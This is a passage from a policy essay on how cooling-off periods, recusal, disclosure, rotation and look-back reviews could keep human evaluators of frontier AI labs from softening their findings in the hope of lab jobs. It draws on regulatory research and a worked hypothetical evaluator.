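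Prices for industrial customers were 5% to 9% lower in the first four years after a state passed its law. From the fifth year on there was no significant difference, and the laws had no significant effect on prices for homes or shops at any point. Law and Long suggest that utilities eventually had to pass rising costs on to customers, and that they may have found other ways to influence commissioners, such as campaign contributions. Price is a rough measure of leniency, though, because a commission can hold prices down by being fair to customers or by being unfair to the utility.

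The laws did affect commissioners' careers. Law and Long traced 97 of the 129 commissioners who left between 1994 and 2005. Those whose state barred them from working on their old cases were about 40 percentage points less likely to take a private-sector job. They had also served about three years less, and the average time served in the group was under seven years. The sample is small, and states that restrict their commissioners may differ in other ways.

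*Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with these laws also had less expertise. Perhaps experts avoided the job, or commissioners who left sooner had less time to learn. Either would be a problem for an organisation that tests frontier models, because a tester who knows too little can miss a danger even without intending to help the lab.

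Kalmenovitz and colleagues have better evidence on how officials respond while still in government, drawn from payroll records for the federal civilian workforce from 2004 to 2021. Section 207's one-year restriction applies only at or above a fixed salary, so an official who wants to keep outside options open can avoid it by earning slightly less. In 33 agencies, unusually many people earned just under that salary. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49% of staff in those agencies respond to the incentive, giving up about $6,400 a year to stay below the threshold.

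The Securities and Exchange Commission provided a useful check, because its staff were exempt from the cooling-off rule until 2014. Their salaries clustered below the rule's salary threshold only after the exemption ended.

If a cooling-off rule for AI evaluators covered only the lead evaluator on each report, people who hoped for a lab job would have a reason to turn down the lead role and do the same work as a deputy.

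Kalmenovitz and colleagues also examined whether the restriction made SEC lawyers tougher. They compared lawyers paid up to $5,000 above the salary line, who were now covered, with lawyers paid up to $5,000 below it. After 2014, the lawyers above the line brought more enforcement actions relative to the others, including more cases that involved fraud or that the defendant fought. This suggests that the hope of outside work had made them lenient. By contrast, deHaan and colleagues had found that SEC lawyers who left for specialist defence firms were tougher than average.

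Before the change, 64% of the lawyers near the line were below it, and afterwards 94% were. The few who stayed above it may never have much wanted to leave, and may have been tough under any rule. The comparison behind the new result can't fully separate this sorting from the effect of the restriction.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues describe two studies of cooling-off periods. Strickland (2020) found that longer periods didn't significantly reduce how often state legislators became lobbyists. Cain and Drutman (2014) found that a one-year restriction on some congressional staff reduced the number of covered staff who became lobbyists, but demand for staff who weren't covered rose by an equivalent amount. Similarly, a lab that couldn't hire METR's lead evaluator for a year might hire the deputy instead.

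### Why a longer wait may achieve so little

No government seems to have tested how a two-year wait would affect officials' leniency, so Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated the effect with a mathematical model. Extending the wait from one year to two would reduce leniency by only 0.5% and the supply of people willing to work for the government by 0.13%. Doubling the disincentive to be lenient, for instance through closer monitoring, would reduce leniency by about 50% and the supply of willing workers by 4.1%.

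These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, a one-year restriction means losing one year of the rest of a career. An official who starts at 23, leaves after 12 years and retires at 65 has 30 years left, so the restriction removes about 3% of the value of leaving, which probably wouldn't change anyone's behaviour much. The monitoring result also follows partly from the assumption that the cost of leniency rises with its square, which means that doubling the cost roughly halves the leniency an official chooses.

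A cooling-off period only slightly reduces the rewards of a lab career that may last for decades, while monitoring makes it riskier for evaluators and academics to soften any finding.

Ruth's case shows what a wait has to do to be effective. Softening her report was worth $32,000 to her on average (a chance 2 percentage points higher of earning an extra $400,000 a year for four years), against an average loss of $25,000 from possible exposure. The effect of a one-year wait depends on what happens to the job in the meantime:

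| What the wait does | Average value of softening |
|---|---|
| There is no wait | $32,000 |
| She loses one of the four years | $24,000 |
| She gets all four years, starting a year later | $32,000 |
| The same, if she values money 5% less for each year she waits | $30,400 |
| She gets all four years, but loses a $150,000 salary while she waits | $29,000 |
| The lab gives the job to someone else a quarter of the time | $24,000 |

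If the wait shortens Ruth's time at the lab by a year, softening is worth less than $25,000 to her, and she does better to be honest even if she has no conscience. But if the wait only postpones the job, nearly all of the temptation remains. Postponement alone would make honesty the better choice only if she valued money about 22% less, or more, for each year of delay.

A wait therefore deters people mainly by making the job less likely or shorter. That could easily happen in AI, where a lab that needs someone now may not keep the post open. Joining a fast-growing company late can also be expensive, because a grant of the same value may buy fewer shares. But if confidential evidence reduced Ruth's chance of exposure to 1%, her average loss would be only $5,000, and none of the waits in the table would come close to deterring her.

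### Protecting findings and protecting secrets

The main proposals for AI include cooling-off periods but leave much of the detail open. Brundage and colleagues want people to wait before moving from an auditor to a lab or from a lab to an auditor. The wait before joining an auditor deals with loyalties and grudges from an old job, but it would also keep out some of the people who know most about how labs work. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting where an auditor lacks expertise, which could partly make up for this loss. For example, someone who had just left a lab might be subcontracted only to explain how its training system works, with no say in whether the lab is safe.

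Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators might have to wait before joining the lab they assessed or one of its competitors. Their first reason is that evaluators who have seen a lab's unreleased research could take that knowledge to a competitor. This supports a wait before joining a competitor, but not before joining the assessed lab, which loses no secrets by hiring them. Their second reason is that evaluators who hope to work at the lab may soften their findings about it, which supports a wait only before joining that lab.

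A lab has an obvious interest in making its evaluators wait before joining a competitor, but not much in making them wait before joining the lab itself. If the lab drafts the contract, it might well require a long wait only for moves to competitors. That cooling-off period would make the conflict of interest worse, because the lab under assessment would become the only one the evaluator could join straight away.

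The bank examiners' rule bars examiners from working for the bank they supervised, but not for its competitors. It therefore helps with only one of the two aims that Charnock and colleagues cite it to support.

Barring evaluators from joining the tested lab's competitors might also protect findings a little. Patent examiners were lenient towards firms near the one that eventually hired them, and an AI evaluator might similarly go easy on every lab that could make an offer. But a ban on joining any lab would remove the incentive that made rating analysts more accurate when banks were hiring. If Ruth can't join the lab she tested but can join its competitors, she has a reason to impress them by finding everything wrong with that lab's model. A ban that covers only the tested lab probably protects findings better.

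A cooling-off period that covers only the labs an evaluator has assessed may still be broad in practice. An evaluator at METR might assess three or four labs in two years, and a ban on joining any of them would rule out most frontier labs.

### Who would take the job, and who would pay for the wait

The most serious objection is that few people can do this work, and a cooling-off period would discourage some of them from doing it. Charnock and colleagues accept that it could make recruitment harder. The estimate of 0.13% from Kalmenovitz and colleagues is not reassuring here, because most federal employees have little prospect of getting the jobs that the restriction makes less valuable, whereas young evaluators may see evaluation as a step towards a job at a lab. Law and Long mention a report that several state lawyers in New York left after the state restricted their later employment in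 1987, though a few departures are weak evidence of the general effect.

Whether a cooling-off period is worth the loss of the people it deters depends on who they are. A one-year wait may put off the people most tempted to please a lab, but it may also put off excellent testers who can't afford a year without pay.

Paying people during a cooling-off period would reduce the burden on them. Under the UK rules, departments should first look for other work for the person, and consider payment if there isn't any. The cost could be manageable for an evaluation organisation. If it had forty staff on similar salaries and two left for labs each year, paying both for a full year would add about 5% to its wage bill.

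Paid leave makes the wait a slightly weaker deterrent, since it would restore the $3,000 that an unpaid year took off the value to Ruth of softening her evaluation. That tradeoff seems worthwhile because it makes it possible to hire people who have no savings. A lab could cancel the effect of an unpaid year anyway by offering a larger signing bonus at the end of it.

The lab shouldn't pay for the leave, because it would then be paying its former evaluator during the period meant to keep them apart. Other work may be better than leave. Ruth could spend the year building tests for general use and take no part in reports on the lab she plans to join. She would also need to stay away from confidential material, or she would have more secrets to take with her.

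### Rotation

Charnock and colleagues also suggest rotating evaluators between successive reviews of a lab, as the American nuclear regulator does with its inspectors. EU regulation similarly bars lead analysts at rating agencies from covering the same company for more than four years.

Rotation is mainly a remedy for familiarity. It doesn't stop anyone from wanting a job at a lab, and it introduces each evaluator to more possible employers. But somebody new will soon look at the same safeguards. If Ruth called them "probably adequate" and her successor finds that they never worked, her colleagues will want to know why. If her chance of exposure rose from 5% to 7%, her average loss would rise to $35,000, more than softening is worth to her. Rotation could do more than a one-year wait to keep her honest, if her successor is willing to criticise her.

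When evaluators rotate, the new one has to learn the lab's systems from the beginning, and a small organisation may have nobody to send. The EU lets its supervisor exempt rating agencies with fewer than 50 employees from rotation. Charnock et al. suggest that organisations short of staff instead have the evaluator's colleagues outside the lab review the findings periodically.

Rotation and cooling-off periods can also interfere with each other. Suppose an evaluator spends three months leading evaluations at each of four labs in a year, and a rule like the one for bank examiners imposes a wait before joining any lab where the evaluator had lead responsibility for at least two of the last twelve months. An evaluator who left at the end of that year would have to wait before joining any of the four.

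### Whether anyone could enforce it

METR, OpenAI and Anthropic are all in California, one of the hardest US states in which to enforce a cooling-off period in an employment contract. State law voids almost any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business. Since 2024, this has applied regardless of where the contract was signed.

Raymond Edwards, a tax manager in Los Angeles, had a contract with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen that barred him, for 18 months after leaving, from doing similar work for clients he had recently served. In 2008 the California Supreme Court ruled the restriction invalid. A promise by METR's staff not to join a lab they had assessed would probably be invalid for the same reason.

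Confidentiality agreements remain enforceable in California, which weakens the case for barring evaluators from working for a lab's competitors. A lab can forbid an evaluator to reveal its secrets without controlling where the evaluator works next. However, no similar agreement can prevent an evaluator from hoping for a job at a lab.

Legislation would avoid the contract problem, as the statutory ban on bank examiners does. A law could make the wait a condition of carrying out a required audit, and penalise both the lab for hiring too early and the evaluator for accepting. Such a law would be harder to justify for academics, many of whom test public models without a contract or official role. A professor who published one paper about Claude would have good reason to resent a year's ban on working for Anthropic.

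The labs could also limit their own hiring of evaluators. Agreeing with one another to do so would carry a serious risk under competition law, because agreements between employers not to hire certain workers can hold down pay. In 2010 the U.S. Department of Justice settled a case against Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over promises not to approach one another's employees. The labs could face a similar case even if their motive were good.

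A no-hire clause in the contract between one lab and one evaluation organisation is less risky, but a court still might not enforce it. In 2007 a California appeal court refused to enforce a no-hire clause in a consulting contract, partly because it covered employees who had never worked for the client. A court would be more likely to enforce a clause that covered only the people who assessed the lab and lasted only one year.

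A lab's safest option may be to announce on its own that it won't hire anyone who has evaluated it in the past year. The legal risk is much lower when competitors haven't agreed to the policy together. The lab could drop the policy whenever it badly wanted to hire someone, but if evaluation reports include the evaluators' names, outsiders could at least notice.

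## Disclosure, recusal and later review

Rules milder than a cooling-off period let evaluators take a job at a lab without waiting, but require them to disclose job talks, step aside from work on the lab during those talks, or accept a review of their old reports after they move. Such rules should deter fewer good recruits than a ban, and California's law against restraining people from a profession is much less of an obstacle to them. Their weakness is that each depends on a visible event, such as an email, an application or a resignation.

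### Telling the ethics office and stepping aside

The US rules for federal officials (5 CFR part 2635, subpart F) are a detailed model for recusal. An official starts "seeking employment" by negotiating with an employer, approaching one about possible work, or answering an employer's approach with anything but a refusal. From then on, the official must stay out of any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect that employer's finances, and should tell whoever assigns the work.

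The duty to recuse ends when either side turns the other down and the talks stop. It also ends if the official sent an unsolicited CV and heard nothing for two months. A CAISI tester who sent Anthropic a CV in March and got no reply could be testing Claude again in May, wanting the job as much as before and perhaps keener to impress.

Recusal can leave an official with very little to do. If it covers work central to the post, the agency can let the official take leave during the job search. A large agency can manage such an absence, but an evaluation organisation with only two people who understand biological weapons would struggle.

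The STOCK Act of 2012 added a deadline for officials who file public financial disclosures, most of them senior. They must notify their ethics office in writing within three business days of starting to negotiate for a job. If the law had been in force when Darleen Druyun, the Air Force official who favoured Boeing, met Boeing's Michael Sears at the airport, her notice would have been due three business days later, on the day she attended the Pentagon meeting about the tankers.

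Druyun was already using her daughter to pass messages to Boeing, so she might well have ignored a filing deadline. A deadline is more useful for officials who mean to behave properly but would otherwise tell themselves that the talks weren't serious yet.

### What disclosure does to advice

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether disclosing a conflict of interest can harm the people it informs. Volunteers acted as estimators or advisers. Estimators looked briefly at jars of coins from a distance and guessed how much money each held, earning more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jars closely and sent the estimators a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others when the estimator guessed high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers were paid for high guesses were told about the conflict.

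| What earned the adviser more | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, and the estimator didn't know | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, and the estimator knew | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00. Estimators who knew of the conflict trusted the advice less, but they discounted it by only about $2.67 more than estimators who didn't know, so their guesses ended up $1.33 higher.

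Cain and his co-authors offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice. They may also feel that biased advice is more acceptable once the recipient has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. The second seems the greater danger for an AI evaluator. After telling her director about a recruiter, she might feel she has done her duty and check less carefully whether the evidence supports "probably adequate".

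Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure helps. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, and so gave less biased advice. An evaluator can likewise avoid part of the conflict by refusing to discuss a job until her report is out, but it is harder for her to stop wanting one.

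Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure worked better when the people receiving advice could also pay to punish the adviser. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias where professionals had a strong norm of putting clients first. An evaluator whose colleagues take impartiality seriously might therefore respond to a disclosure rule differently from a student in a coin-jar experiment.

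Readers may not know how to adjust for a conflict of interest, even when it is disclosed. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial at the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and found that peer reviewers who saw authors' conflicts of interest gave papers much the same scores as reviewers who didn't. Similarly, a minister who reads that one of an evaluation's four authors is talking to the lab about a job wouldn't know whether to treat "low risk" as "moderate risk" or accept it as written.

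Even a manager may hesitate to act on a disclosure. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people can feel pressure to follow advice they have just learned to distrust, because rejecting it would look like an accusation. A director might similarly feel awkward about taking an honest colleague off a project because she mentioned an email.

None of these experiments offered anyone a career, and most of the stakes were small. They are still a good reason not to rely on a disclosure statement at the end of a report. Telling a manager about the conflict is more promising, provided that a rule written in advance sets out what happens next, so that nobody has to judge the person who disclosed it.

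### Going back over a departed analyst's work

Since the Dodd-Frank reforms, American credit rating agencies have had to carry out look-back reviews under Section 15E(h) of the Securities Exchange Act. The rule applies when a former analyst works for a company whose debt the agency rates, or for a firm that issues or sells such debt. If the analyst helped determine the rating in the year before the agency acted on it, the agency must check whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating and revise it if appropriate.

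Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17g-8, a credit rating agency that finds that a conflict of interest influenced a rating must promptly publish either a new rating or a confirmation of the old one, with an explanation. If it has done neither within 15 days of the discovery, it must place the rating on watch, which warns investors that the rating may change. The European Union requires agencies to review a longer period, the previous two years of an analyst's relevant work, when the analyst joins a company he or she helped to rate.

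American credit rating agencies must also report to the Securities and Exchange Commission when someone who worked for them in the past five years joins a company they rated in the year before the move. The rule applies if that person was a senior officer, helped rate the company or supervised someone who did. The commission publishes these reports.

Outsiders have probably learned more from the public reports than from the reviews. An agency that reviews its own rating is reluctant to announce that a former employee corrupted it. The agency may also be unable to tell, since a rating one notch above a competitor's could reflect an honest disagreement. Cornaggia and colleagues used the reported moves to find the bias in departing analysts' ratings. AI evaluators could publish a similar list of moves at almost no cost, but a field this small would take many years to produce enough of them to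 analyse.

A look-back review of an AI evaluation could use several methods described in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body. The forum meant them for outsiders checking a lab's work, but reviewers could also use them to check an evaluator's. A reviewer could rerun tests, concentrating on results that were surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Other reviewers could examine whether the tests measured the right thing, or trace the reasoning from the results to the conclusion.

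In the invented case of Ruth, a rerun with twenty attempts at each task would show fourteen break-ins instead of the nine she had reported. A check of her reasoning would show that she had called the lab's safeguards "probably adequate" without seeing the records she had requested, but not why she had done so.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that rerunning an evaluation requires a nearly identical model and full documentation, which are often hard to get. The lab may have retired the model by the time Ruth changes jobs, and her reviewer would then depend on whatever records she kept. *Best Practice*, a guide from the AAIMES Network of government AI institutes around the world, recommends keeping full logs and recording which settings the evaluator tried, which she discarded and why. It also advises evaluators to read transcripts of failed runs. A reviewer with Ruth's logs could read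 the transcripts of failed runs that she never examined.

Ruth's former colleagues know the work best and could review it, but they may hope to follow her to a lab. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. That body would be better placed to do look-back reviews, if it could get access to the models.

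A later reviewer could have trouble getting access, because the lab that now employs Ruth also controls the model she tested. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects and the joint tests run by government institutes. It finds that evaluators who designed tests without controlling the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. A reviewer who has to ask the lab's permission to rerun a test would be in much the same position.

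Even an unreliable review could change Ruth's calculation. Softening her report was worth $32,000 to her on average, against an average loss of $25,000 from a 5% chance of exposure. Suppose she then has a 30% chance of joining the lab and, if she joins, a look-back review has a 20% chance of catching the softening. That adds about 6 percentage points to her chance of exposure and raises her average loss to about $55,000, which is more than the $32,000 gain.

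If confidentiality had cut her ordinary chance of exposure to 1%, the review would raise her average loss from $5,000 to $35,000, which is still just enough to deter her. A one-year wait fell far short of deterring her. But the $35,000 figure assumes that exposure would cost her $500,000 even after the move, and a lab might keep her on despite it. If exposure after the move cost her only half as much, her average loss would be $20,000, and she would gain by softening unless she would give up more than $12,000 to avoid being dishonest.

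### What AI evaluators' rules cover

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association whose founding members include METR, SecureBio, Transluce and RAND. Its standard for independent evaluations is AEF-1, by Stosz and others (2025). According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions. Adan and colleagues describe AEF-1 as a test of whether a particular evaluation had enough access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about its methods. An evaluation could do well on all four while its lead author had a job application pending at the lab.

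The standard also has terms on conflicts of interest, and SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, has published an account of how it meets them. SecureBio discloses its funding, refuses funding that depends on the results, and gives developers no organisational or financial control over its work. It also promises to disclose "other potential conflicts of interest relevant to the assessment". That would cover a job offer, but the account doesn't mention jobs.

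Other evaluators' public statements are similar. METR commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies. Apollo Research has contracts with organisations it evaluates but won't take grants or investments from them. Apollo could extend its recusal rule for financial interests to talks about future jobs, as the federal statute does, by adding one sentence to its published policy.

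Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada advises evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and their interests in the evaluation, so that readers can judge whether they need further testing. The advice does not specifically cover jobs that an evaluator is seeking or has been offered. The AAIMES Network guide has no conflict-of-interest rule in its main text, but it covers only automated testing methods, so little can be inferred from the omission.

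These documents are explicit about money but cover job talks only in general terms. An honest evaluator with a signed offer would surely see that those terms apply. It is less clear whether they cover coffee with a friend at the lab who mentions that her team is growing. The evaluator has to decide whether that conversation counts, even though she has a reason to decide that it doesn't.

Charnock and colleagues address future jobs directly in their proposals for embedded evaluators. Besides waiting periods, they suggest that evaluators disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, under rules modelled on those for company auditors. Before accepting a client, and every year afterwards, an American audit firm must describe in writing any relationship that might reasonably bear on its independence, discuss the possible effects, and affirm that it is independent.

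A yearly disclosure statement would be too infrequent for an evaluator who works among the lab's staff every day. If she made hers in January and a manager asked in February whether she might want a job, the conversation could go undisclosed for eleven months. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to publish reports at least quarterly, so a new statement with each report would cut the longest gap to about three months. A duty to report such contact within three days, like the one in the STOCK Act, would be better still.

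In 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum set minimum conditions for embedded work. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts, and avoid both significant commercial ties and payments "or other rewards" that depend on the outcome. An ordinary job offer wouldn't break that last condition. A job promised in return for a mild report clearly would, but a lab is unlikely to put such a promise in writing.

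Recusal is also more disruptive for an embedded evaluator, because she would have to leave the lab's offices rather than switch to another project there. Her replacement would start with the same disadvantage as an evaluator who rotates in.

State laws could make these duties compulsory. Under California's SB 813, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, organisations can earn an official designation by showing "expertise, independence, and documented methods" for evaluating AI. The agency granting it could treat a working procedure for reporting discussions about jobs at AI labs as part of showing independence. Connecticut's pilot programme, which can select up to five organisations, would be an easy place to test such a procedure.

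Kalkar and colleagues expect that some of these organisations will be individual consultants. A consultant who works alone has no manager to tell, so the disclosure would have to go to the state body. There is also no colleague to take over, so recusal would mean cancelling the evaluation.

The European Union's AI Act takes a more public approach with its scientific panel, a group of experts who advise the AI Office on general-purpose models. Article 68 requires every expert to be independent of AI providers and to publish a declaration of interests, and it requires the AI Office to manage conflicts. Public declarations work well for shares and consulting fees but badly for job talks, because people usually hide a job search from their current employer. An expert might leave the talks out or wait to declare them until the offer was certain. Experts would probably be more honest in a confidential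 notice to an ethics officer.

### Universities and journals

Universities tend to impose broad disclosure duties. The University of Oxford's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff and students to disclose activities that might create an actual or perceived conflict. An internship or part-time post at a lab is clearly an activity, and an interview probably is too, but a plan to apply next year is harder to count as one.

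The Francis Crick Institute's *Conflict of Interest policy* gives the example of researchers who may benefit, directly or indirectly, from the dissemination of results "in a particular way or at a particular time". The institute does biomedical research, but the phrase also fits a student who gently words a finding about an AI lab, or holds it back until after a job interview there.

Journals differ in whether their disclosure rules cover future jobs. The standard form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors mainly covers the past 36 months, with a general question about other interests. Nature group journals define a competing interest to include "anticipated employment" by an organisation that may gain or lose from the paper. This is one of the few rules that explicitly mention future jobs, and AI conferences could copy its wording.

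A declaration could still be out of date by the time a paper is published. A student might submit a paper about a lab's safeguards in May with nothing to declare, interview there in August and accept a job in October, before the paper appears in December. A conference could require authors to update their declarations when they submit the final version, which would reveal the job but not any softening in the original draft.

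Recusal doesn't fit academic work easily, because professors aren't assigned to study a particular lab, such as Anthropic. But a student who is applying to a lab could partly recuse themselves by letting a co-author with no such plans score the results and write the conclusion. When the model is available to everyone, public replication can replace a look-back review, and it can happen whether or not anyone has changed jobs.

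### A recruiter writes to Ruth

Suppose that on the tenth day of Ruth's three-week assessment, one of the lab's recruiters sends her a friendly email asking whether she would like to talk. Her organisation has adopted a version of the federal rules, together with a look-back review like the rating agencies'. What they require depends on what she does next:

| What Ruth does | Must she tell her director? | Must she step aside? | Will anyone review her old reports? |
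|---|---|---|---|
| Hopes for a job before any email arrives | No | No | No |
| Replies "no, thank you" | Only if the policy covers every approach | No | No |
| Replies "yes, but after this project" | Yes | Yes | Only if she joins |
| Applies later and hears nothing for two months | Yes | Yes, until the two months are up | Only if she joins |
| Joins the lab the following year | Yes | Yes, from the first talks | Yes |

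If Ruth answers honestly that she would like to talk when the project is over, she has to hand the project to a colleague the same day. Her director shouldn't ask the colleague just to finish it, because Ruth chose the tasks and the number of attempts while she was hoping for a job at the lab. The colleague has eleven days to reconsider those choices and run the tests again. If that isn't enough, the director would have to ask the lab for an extension or publish with a note identifying which decisions were Ruth's.

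The lab can trigger a recusal whenever it likes. If a recruiter writes to the most thorough tester on the team, she may have to leave the assessment, even if the recruiter does not know she is working on it. A contract could require the lab to keep its recruiters away from the assigned team until the report is out. This would be much narrower than a ban on hiring, and it would also spare testers from having to choose between a possible job and the assessment.

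When a lab's recruiter approaches an evaluator who is assessing that lab, her easiest response is to refuse. Refusing keeps her on the project and doesn't stop her from writing to the recruiter a month later. She may mean it when she refuses, but she now knows that the lab is interested in her, so a job there looks more realistic than before. Yet under the rules she has less of a conflict than a colleague who admitted to wanting the job. An organisation can partly address this by requiring staff to report every approach from a lab they are assessing, including the ones they turn down.

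No version of the rules would have applied to Ruth during the first nine days. Her organisation could have asked her beforehand whether she would consider working at the lab within two years. Some people would lie, and others might not know. But if thirty of forty evaluators truthfully said yes, recusing them all would leave ten people to assess every frontier lab, perhaps none of whom would know how to test for network break-ins.

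An organisation doesn't need to know who is hoping for a job if it reviews reports at random, regardless of who wrote them or where the writers work now. If it re-examined a quarter of its reports and each review had a one-in-five chance of catching any softening, Ruth's chance of exposure would rise by 5 percentage points whether or not she ever joined the lab. Her average loss would rise from $25,000 to $50,000. Where confidentiality had reduced it to $5,000, it would rise to $30,000, slightly less than the $32,000 that softening is worth to her. An organisation that publishes 24 assessments a year would have to re-examine six of them, using staff who could otherwise test new models.
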